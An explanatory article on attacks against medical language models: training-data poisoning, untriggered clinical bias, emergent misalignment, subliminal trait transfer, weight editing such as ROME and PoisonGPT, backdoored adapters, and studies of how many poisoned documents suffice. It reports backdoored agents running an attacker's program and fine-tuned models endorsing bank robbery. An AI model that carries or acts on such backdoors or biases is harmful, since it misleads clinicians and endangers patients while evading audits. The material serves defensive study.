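Unlike chatbots, these models could only continue a text. To test them, the researchers supplied a medical term followed by a word such as "risks" or "treatment" and let the model write a passage. They then had people read hundreds of these passages for potential harm. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the clinical reviewers worked blind.

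The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of false text that still had an effect, this time using articles about vaccines and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. According to the paper, as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The 4.8% is presumably in percentage points, since a review of hundreds of passages could hardly detect a relative increase that small. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning.

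The evidence for this well-known figure is fairly weak. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives its p-value as 0.038, so if the poison had no effect, a rise this large would still appear by chance about once in 26 tries. The evidence for harm at 0.5% and 1% does not depend on that borderline result.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including questions from medical licensing exams. This is weak evidence that poisoning left their medical knowledge intact, because models this small probably do little better than guessing on such exams and so had little knowledge to damage.

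Three simple remedies also failed to reduce harmful output significantly. For the model with 0.001% poison, the researchers tried adding an instruction to follow the best evidence and, separately, adding a relevant PubMed abstract to the prompt. They also fine-tuned a model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers. At the lowest dose, though, the poison had added only about five points of harm, so even a complete cure would have been hard to detect. Alber and colleagues also caution that models trained to follow instructions might respond better. (They had more success with a screen that checks a model's output against a database of medical facts.)

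The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that an attacker would have to poison the same share of a larger dataset. The researchers poisoned only models they had trained for the experiment, although an account by NYU Langone, the hospital where they work, describes it as an attack on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

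### Poisoned advice about real patients

Poisoned fine-tuning of a clinical model goes back at least to Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. They fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical model with the same design as GPT-2, on 65,000 Mayo Clinic notes about breast cancer. For the attack, they used GPT-3.5 to write training answers that included a term that did not belong. In one example, mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, replaced Tylenol as a treatment for pain.

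With an oncologist's advice, the researchers wrote 44 test questions about treatment and side effects, which they expanded to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs by using synonyms. The poisoned models used the inserted terms much more often than the clean ones, while automatic measures of text quality stayed similar. Das and colleagues call the inserted term a "trigger word", but it appears in the answer and not in the question, so this was untriggered bias by the usual definition. They measured success by counting the words, which does not show how often the advice would have misled a doctor. (They also inserted wrong drugs by editing the weights, which produced less fluent answers.)

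Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) later made a much larger comparison in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database also used in BadCLM, and kept 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The three tasks for each note were to decide whether the patient should have the Covid-19 vaccine, suggest a drug, and list the tests needed for a diagnosis.

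For every note and task, the researchers generated an honest answer and a malicious one. The malicious answers advised against the vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin to the drugs, or ordered an ultrasound, an X-ray, a CT scan and an MRI regardless of need. Taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding. The answers also had to sound reasonable, so a malicious answer about the vaccine, for example, explained how the vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness.

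Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on the honest answers and another on the malicious ones. Their published method has no distinct trigger, although their introduction describes poisoned models as behaving normally until a secret trigger appears. Both copies trained on the same questions with the same wording, which the test also used, so the attack affects every patient. The table gives the share of test notes for which a model made each recommendation.

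| Model | Vaccine, before fine-tuning | Vaccine, clean | Vaccine, poisoned | Drug pair, clean | Drug pair, poisoned | Ultrasound, clean | Ultrasound, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
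| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 36.0% | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% | 23.9% | 84.6% |

The differences between the clean and poisoned copies are far too large to be due to chance. The poisoned copies made similar recommendations for 200 patients from a different source, case summaries in published articles. Some of the advice was dangerous, including ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

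But this attacker had a lot of control. Yang and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model and distributes the altered weights, and they appear to have trained the models in the table on malicious answers alone. When they mixed honest and malicious answers, the effect grew with the malicious share, as expected from the formula $k/(k+m)$. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at around 75%. They conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples, so a supplier who contributed a few to a mostly honest dataset would achieve much less.

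Exam scores gave little away. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Task used for fine-tuning | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| Drugs | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Tests | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The poisoned models also scored close to the clean ones on two other medical benchmarks, with two exceptions. The poisoned vaccine model scored 3.7 points lower on MedMCQA, and the poisoned drug model scored 6.5 points lower on PubMedQA. Both gaps are larger than the reported sampling errors would explain. But the three clean models also differed from one another by up to 6 points on PubMedQA, so a developer could easily attribute such a drop to ordinary variation.

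All of these models are now generations old, so the study doesn't measure how susceptible current systems are. In the study, GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models, which is a reason to doubt that progress alone solves the problem.

### Telling a bias from an opinion

An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger can test for it by comparing one model's answers to the same note with and without the trigger. When the bias needs no trigger, the auditor has to compare the model's answers with those of a clean reference model or with an agreed right answer, and often neither is available.

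The vaccine column shows that, before any fine-tuning, the models in the study recommended the vaccine in 8% to 100% of cases. An untouched Llama 2 70B recommended it less often than a poisoned GPT-4o. When the untouched models didn't recommend the vaccine, they also gave medical reasons, such as a severe chronic illness or a weakened immune system. Some of these reasons may be sound for a particular patient, and a poisoned model gives much the same ones. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing should get about half right, so GPT-4 probably classed nearly all the malicious answers as clean.

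Bias towards the drug pair is easier to recognise. No untouched model suggested the pair for more than 3% of patients, so a model that suggests it for 60% is obviously faulty, whatever the cause. Bias is hardest to recognise where competent doctors disagree. Untouched models ordered a CT scan for between 16% and 80% of the same patients, and an attacker could benefit from a shift within that range.

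Small shifts are hard to detect even when the right answer is known. Suppose an unpoisoned summariser omits a completed course of physiotherapy in 5% of notes and a poisoned one in 7%. An auditor would have to check about 2,200 notes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an insurer that processes a million such claims a year, the difference would amount to 20,000 extra omissions.

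The measured damage from poisoning also depends on which model the poisoned one is compared with. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, on false statements about capital cities, and trained a copy in the same way on true statements. On a broad knowledge test, the poisoned model scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below the copy, which suggests that the false statements caused little of the drop.

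The main experiment tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts its influence on a decision. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and seven older models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with no trigger. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers then used each model in a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contained the capital, and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice of card.

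The falsely trained models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained copies did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the false capital's share of choices rose from 0.3% to 2.7%, and the share of correct choices fell from 99.4% to 96.1%. So the effect on decisions was much smaller than the answers to direct questions suggested.

Direct tests of the facts could also miss the damage. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 facts, which looked intact, accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Retraining on the truth sometimes left a similar gap between recalling a fact and using it. In one set of runs, poisoned models gave the right capital at least 96% of the time after correction but won only 11% of games, slightly worse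 than chance. Clean models with the same extra training won 88%. In another set, where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the models kept most of their ability to win games.

Recalling capital cities is very different from clinical judgement, and a rule that combines seven answers can tolerate an error that would matter in a single medical field. Still, a hospital that asks a model whether a drug is safe would learn little about how the model presents that drug in its summaries and recommendations.

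Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 later answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 repeated the posts' figure of 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

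### Bad advice that spreads

Training a model on poisoned medical advice can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to medicine. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was first reported in 2025 in research on computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then made alarming statements in unrelated conversations, such as that humans should be enslaved.

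OpenAI researchers found that wrong health advice has the same effect (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated 6,000 health questions and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They did the same for seven other subjects, including law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set, they tested it with 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

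Fine-tuning on wrong advice about any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did no harm. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. On average, subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch bad training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise reports that harmless versions of such datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, so fine-tuning in itself cannot be the explanation.

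Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. One feature that stood out was active, in ordinary text, on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. In their account, imitating a malicious character makes bad medical advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but the model also takes on the character's other habits.

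The size of the effect varies widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts in 27% of attempts (360 of 1,344). Wang and colleagues, who counted misaligned answers more strictly than Betley and colleagues, saw misalignment once a quarter of the health data was subtly wrong. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's performance and safety deteriorate sharply once 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect.

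Yet in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half of the training data, five of six small models showed negligible misalignment, including both models trained on bad medical advice. The safe threshold evidently depends on the model, the other training data and how researchers count misaligned answers.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can repair a misaligned model quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that insecure code had misaligned on correct health advice, and after 35 small training steps, about 140 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.5%. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones cut misalignment by about a third, while deleting the same quarter had little measurable effect. A hospital that finds some bad records in its training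 data might therefore do better to correct them than to delete them.

This spread is mostly a nuisance to an attacker who wants to bias a model quietly towards one drug. Broad misbehaviour could alert a hospital to a problem in its medical data, and a hospital would soon stop using a clinical assistant that recommends bank robbery. But ordinary chat data can suppress the spread, so a model that behaves well on general questions may still give bad medical advice.

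### Traits passed on through harmless-looking text

In the attacks described so far, a sufficiently expert reader could in principle find the false statements in the training data, but this is not possible with subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, had a teacher model generate training data for a student model. Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

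In one experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of these outputs, without the instruction about cats. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The training data contains no mention of animals, so a human reviewer would have no reason to object to it.

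Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the adapter's rank, which determines its size, and tended to be strongest at intermediate ranks. It vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one set of runs, a student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in at most 20% when the prompt named a different assistant. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

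Medical models could still be affected despite these limits. Their developers often use adapters, and a hospital may well use the same system prompt in training and in daily use. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used a similar method to pass on social prejudices rather than a harmless preference for wolves. They first fine-tuned a teacher model on about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice about extreme sports, which made it less likely to refuse the next step. They then gave it a prejudice as a standing instruction, such as that poor people are lazy, and had it write stories or computer code. Filters removed every text that mentioned the targeted group, even indirectly. Finally, they fine-tuned untampered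 student models on up to 3,700 of the remaining stories, or on the code.

The test used questions that the accompanying text does not settle, so "unknown" is the only right answer. The bias score rises when a model picks the stereotyped answer instead. For student models trained on stories, it rose by an average of 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16 for OLMo 2 7B. Training on code raised it by an average of 8 points, and training on mathematics had essentially no effect. These figures use the highest score reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

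The prejudice also appeared in free text. Among Llama student models trained to associate poor people with laziness, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged biased rose from 19% to about 80%. The shift was fairly specific. In one model, the score for bias against Muslims rose by 32 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3. Cho and colleagues report that general test scores changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. Some of those changes are smaller than the normal effect of a single problem on the coding test score, so the units may be wrong and the real losses larger.

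The attack works best when teacher and student come from the same model family. With stories from a Llama teacher, the average effect on Mistral fell from 19 points to 7, and OLMo became slightly less biased than before. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which model the victim plans to train. The attack also depended on the teacher's dangerous sports advice, because stories from an ordinary teacher given the same prejudiced instruction made students less biased.

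Hospitals have a particular reason to train on synthetic records, which let them share data without exposing real patients. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a medical bias, such as recommending less pain relief for one group. Clinical notes are free text, and in that respect they resemble stories more than mathematics, but neither team tested whether they could carry such a bias.

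## Tampering with the weights directly

Anyone with a copy of a model's file can change its weights without getting false examples into somebody else's training data. One way is to fine-tune the model privately on bad answers and distribute the result, as in the attack that produced the poisoned vaccine advice. Model editing is quicker and more precise. It replaces a single fact, and the attacker needs only one sentence stating the new version.

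Researchers developed model editing to update outdated facts without the expense of retraining a large model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the qualities that make editing useful for this also suit an attacker. Free software libraries let people with little programming experience edit many models. One method, after some preparation, changes ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds.

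### How an edit replaces one fact

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward network that processes each word separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements, scrambling the subject of each and then restoring the model's internal activity one piece at a time.

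Scrambling the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single internal state, in a middle layer at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks contributed far more to this recovery than the attention heads.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat these networks as a kind of lookup table. The first half of the network turns a subject, such as insulin, into a list of numbers *k*, called the key. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix *W* to produce the value, $v = Wk$, which encodes what the model has learned about insulin.

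An edit changes the matrix so that the same key retrieves a different value, $v^*$. In its simplest form, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by the difference between the new and old values, multiplied by the overlap $k^{\top}k'/k^{\top}k$, so it doesn't change if the overlap is zero. If the key for aspirin has an overlap of 0.02 with the key for insulin, the output for aspirin shifts by 2% of that difference.

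Mathematicians call this correction a rank-one update because two lists of numbers determine all of it, however large the matrix. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit damage to other stored facts.

The key depends mainly on the subject, so an edit can work even when the user words the question differently. For the same reason, the edit is most likely to accidentally damage other facts about that subject and facts about similar subjects.

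This kind of edit suits facts that the model recalls from its weights. The insurer's summariser takes the seven weeks of physiotherapy from the doctor's note, so an attacker has no stored fact to replace. But if the insurer also asked a model how long patients should try physiotherapy before a scan, an attacker could change the answer from six weeks to twelve, and the patient with seven weeks would no longer qualify.

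Editing can also plant a backdoor, which could affect the summariser. Youssef and colleagues describe a method, BadEdit, that can do this with as few as 15 poisoned examples in about two minutes. They give the example of a bank's model that approves any loan application containing the trigger.

ROME makes one edit at a time. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026).

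### A test on a thousand medical facts

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tried rank-one edits of 1,025 medical facts on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, one of them specialised in medicine. GPT-4o wrote the test entries, including false claims such as that insulin treats low blood sugar rather than high. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 fully consistent with the intended false claim.

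They changed a single matrix, which they say holds about 1.1% of a model's weights. In GPT-J, the oldest of the four models, the matrix holds about 67 million of the 6 billion weights, but about 20,000 numbers determine the entire change.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, an earlier version of the study with 1,038 facts, give these figures for GPT-J:

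| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False completion more probable than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Text on related aspects moved closer to the false claim | – | 79.8% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.82 | 7.82 |

The third row shows that the false claim often affected what the model wrote about other aspects of the subject. After an edit to the model's description of what ramipril, a drug that lowers blood pressure, is used for, the model also gave a false account of how the drug works. However, an edit that changed the text at random would score around 50% on this measure, so the 79.8% should be compared with 50% rather than with zero.

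Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. The unchanged figure shows that the edit did not damage the model's general command of language. But perplexity is a poor test for damage to other medical facts, because each fact comes up so rarely that losing dozens of them would barely affect the average.

For a harder test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. After editing, Llama 3 8B answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original model. This figure includes any changes from one wrong option to another. It is far below the 99.7% for direct completions, probably because an exam question usually requires the model to apply a fact to a patient. The experiments with capital cities showed a similar gap between repeating a false fact and applying it.

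The researchers compared their editing method with fine-tuning one layer on the same false statements. Editing was more successful, including on reworded prompts, and disturbed unrelated answers less. It could also weaken a model's refusals. An edited Llama 3 complied with 58% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, up from 2% before editing.

### Lower success rates in later tests

Researchers usually score edits generously. They feed the model the target answer word by word, check whether it predicts each next word, and stop at the end of the target. If the model predicts a wrong word, it is still given the correct one before predicting the next, so early mistakes don't carry forward. The score also ignores anything the model would have added afterwards, such as a contradiction.

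In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. On questions that Llama 2 had originally got wrong, the average success rate of six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. ROME did better than most, with 58.5% on Llama 2 and 69.1% on Llama 3. After 1,000 consecutive edits to the same model, success rates averaged about 10%.

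In 2023, Han and colleagues measured success by comparing the probabilities of two completions. In 2024, they measured it by matching words. Both measures probably overstate how often a doctor would see the false claim in a freely written answer.

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used editing to insert correct answers to medical exam questions that three small models had got wrong. ROME succeeded on only 23% to 50% of the questions, depending on the model and the exam. The edited models also kept only 56% to 63% of the answers they had got right on other topics. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, which even a small disturbance could change. Changing one short fact, such as a maximum dose, may be easier for an attacker than inserting exam answers.

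Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested deliberately harmful edits. With ROME they found:

| Model | Gives the false answer | Uses it in related questions | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 58% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 56% | 41% |

Before the edits, the first two figures were between 21% and 26% for all three models. Mao and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to detect because they largely preserve a model's general abilities. That is difficult to reconcile with the last column, since the edits changed at least half of the unrelated answers.

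The evidence on side effects is mixed. Yang, Sun and colleagues saw only minor ones from single edits, and newer methods can cause less damage. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts its changes to directions that hardly affect the model's existing knowledge. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models edited with AlphaEdit kept up to 87% of their previously correct answers. Even an edit with obvious side effects might go unnoticed in a hospital that has only the edited copy, because the extra errors would look like those of a mediocre model.

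### Edits and later fine-tuning

A hospital that downloads an edited model will often fine-tune it on its own records, which may or may not remove the edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited older models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary reasoning questions. When they used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in Llama 2, the success rate was 86%. Training an adapter lowered this to 76%, and fine-tuning the whole model lowered it to 23%. In GPT-J, however, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 99% to 98%.

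AlphaEdit's changes were generally easier to erase. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, adapter training cut the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary answers hardly depend on the directions AlphaEdit uses, which makes those directions safe to edit but also lets fine-tuning overwrite them without harming those answers.

These experiments used batches of at least 100 edits, so they do not show how long a single edit would last. Even so, fine-tuning a suspect model for another purpose is an unreliable way to clean it.

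### PoisonGPT, a rigged download

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that privacy rules often require hospitals to run models on their own computers. Developers can download open models for this purpose from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how a tampered model could spread this way. They used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made the original. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false claim.

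The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. But ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, and a history quiz might well have revealed the error. Their general point still holds, because no benchmark can cover every fact that an attacker might change.

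The demonstration also depended on the victim overlooking a missing letter. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that this mistake is easy to avoid, and that only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload models under its real name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two announced what they had done. They worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, so they had a commercial interest in the problem.

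An attacker can spread a tampered model without imitating a famous name. Youssef and colleagues describe someone who publishes a model that is better at summarising news but also contains a few malicious edits. The improvement attracts users, and the site does not check whether the training described on the page accounts for all the changes to the weights.

### Adapters and merged models

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an adapter. A hospital might download a base model from a reputable company and add a stranger's adapter for writing discharge letters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that the user has all the adapter's weights but cannot independently verify who made it, how, or from what data. Checking the base model does not help, because the adapter changes the model's behaviour afterwards.

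An attacker can add a backdoor to a useful adapter that someone else built. *LoRATK* (2024) trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it with a harmless one by adding their weights together. The merge required no further training and did not reduce the harmless adapter's performance on its main task. An attacker could do the same to a popular adapter for clinical notes and publish the result as a new version.

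Developers also merge whole models, often by averaging their weights, to combine their strengths. A merged model may include weights from several publishers, even though its download page prominently names only the person who merged them. Averaging would dilute a malicious change, but not necessarily enough to make it harmless.

### Hijacked accounts and vendors

Someone who steals a publisher's password could replace a trusted model with an altered one under the same name. Checking the web address would not reveal the change, and software that always fetches the latest version would install the altered file automatically. A hospital can avoid this by staying on a fixed version and checking the file's hash, provided the version it first chose was clean.

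Many hospitals and insurers buy a finished product rather than download a model themselves. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker poisons a vendor's medical model, which the vendor then sells to dozens or hundreds of institutions. The attacker could be a foreign state, a competitor or an employee. The scenario uses poisoned training data, but an employee with access to the finished weights could alter them directly.

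A vendor's staff have changed a product's answers without permission before, though not through its weights. In May 2025, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That change was easy to notice because it was crude, and easy to reverse because it was text. A slight change to the weights that affected only answers about one drug would not be easy to notice or reverse.

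There is much less evidence that anyone has attacked a hospital or insurer this way. Goh and colleagues, discussing tampered weights in October 2026, cite laboratory research and name no affected institution. This is only weakly reassuring, because few people would investigate an occasional wrong answer.

Software that makes a model faster or smaller can also change its behaviour and even activate a hidden backdoor, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*. A hospital must therefore test the exact build it will deploy.

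### Files that run malicious code

News reports about "malicious models" often concern a different attack. Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights, and a computer may run that code when someone loads the model. The attacker is then targeting the computer, perhaps to steal patient records or get into the hospital's network, and the model itself may still answer every medical question correctly.

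In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that, when loaded, ran code connecting the victim's computer to an outside machine. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, prevents this kind of attack, and scanners can search other formats for suspicious instructions.

Neither measure helps against an edited model like PoisonGPT. Its file can be free of malicious code, since the false fact is stored as small changes to the model's weights. A hospital that sees "no threats found" beside a download therefore has some evidence that the file is safe for its computers, but none that the model will give the right dose.

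## How many poisoned examples are needed, and how long the effect lasts

An attacker who edits a model's weights needs only one false sentence, but one who can only contribute training data has to get enough poisoned examples into the training set. The effect of those examples then has to survive any further training by the vendor or the hospital.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously stated the amount of poisoned data as a share, often 0.1%. Large models look safe by that measure, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

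### 250 documents

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. In each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

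Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the level at which the text is noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked equally well on both.

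Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

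An attacker would have to post far more than 250 documents to get 250 into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in website comments would reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages, and simulated what happens to a planted comment when developers extract and filter the text. About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so 250 successes would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated software.

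### The same pattern in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which made little difference to the attack. The formula that best fitted their results was

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. The success rate depends on *n* only through the product $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$. When *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, $\ln n$ grows by a factor of 1.67, and between three and four extra poisoned examples are enough to cancel that. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

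OpenAI's GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In sets of 1,000, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates tested.

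*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found much the same in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Its models learned to answer "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger, and did so almost every time after 20 to 50 poisoned examples.

### Harder behaviours need more

Producing gibberish, switching language and saying "Sure" are about the simplest behaviours an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they did not test realistic later training.

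In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned data. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, made the finished agent issue the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing a rare string. This figure comes from a single training run, and it overstates how often a single attempt would work, because the team ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. With 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training set, the rate averaged 10.5%.

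A different trigger, a company's name in a file path, did far better at that higher dose, with a rate of 92.7%. Such a name could easily occur in a user's own request. But a model that issued the command in just 8% of attempts could have the same chance of issuing it at least once in 32 tries. An attacker gets many tries against a busy agent, whereas an insurer's software may summarise each note only once.

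These results are not strictly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, who tested their models before any further training. Still, other evidence also suggests that difficulty matters. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried to make OpenAI's models write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year. Most of the models did not learn this, even from 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000.

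| Study | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | writes gibberish | 250 documents | works at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues | switches to German (GPT-3.5) | 50 to 90 | over 80% |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | answers "Sure" | 20 to 50 | close to 100% |
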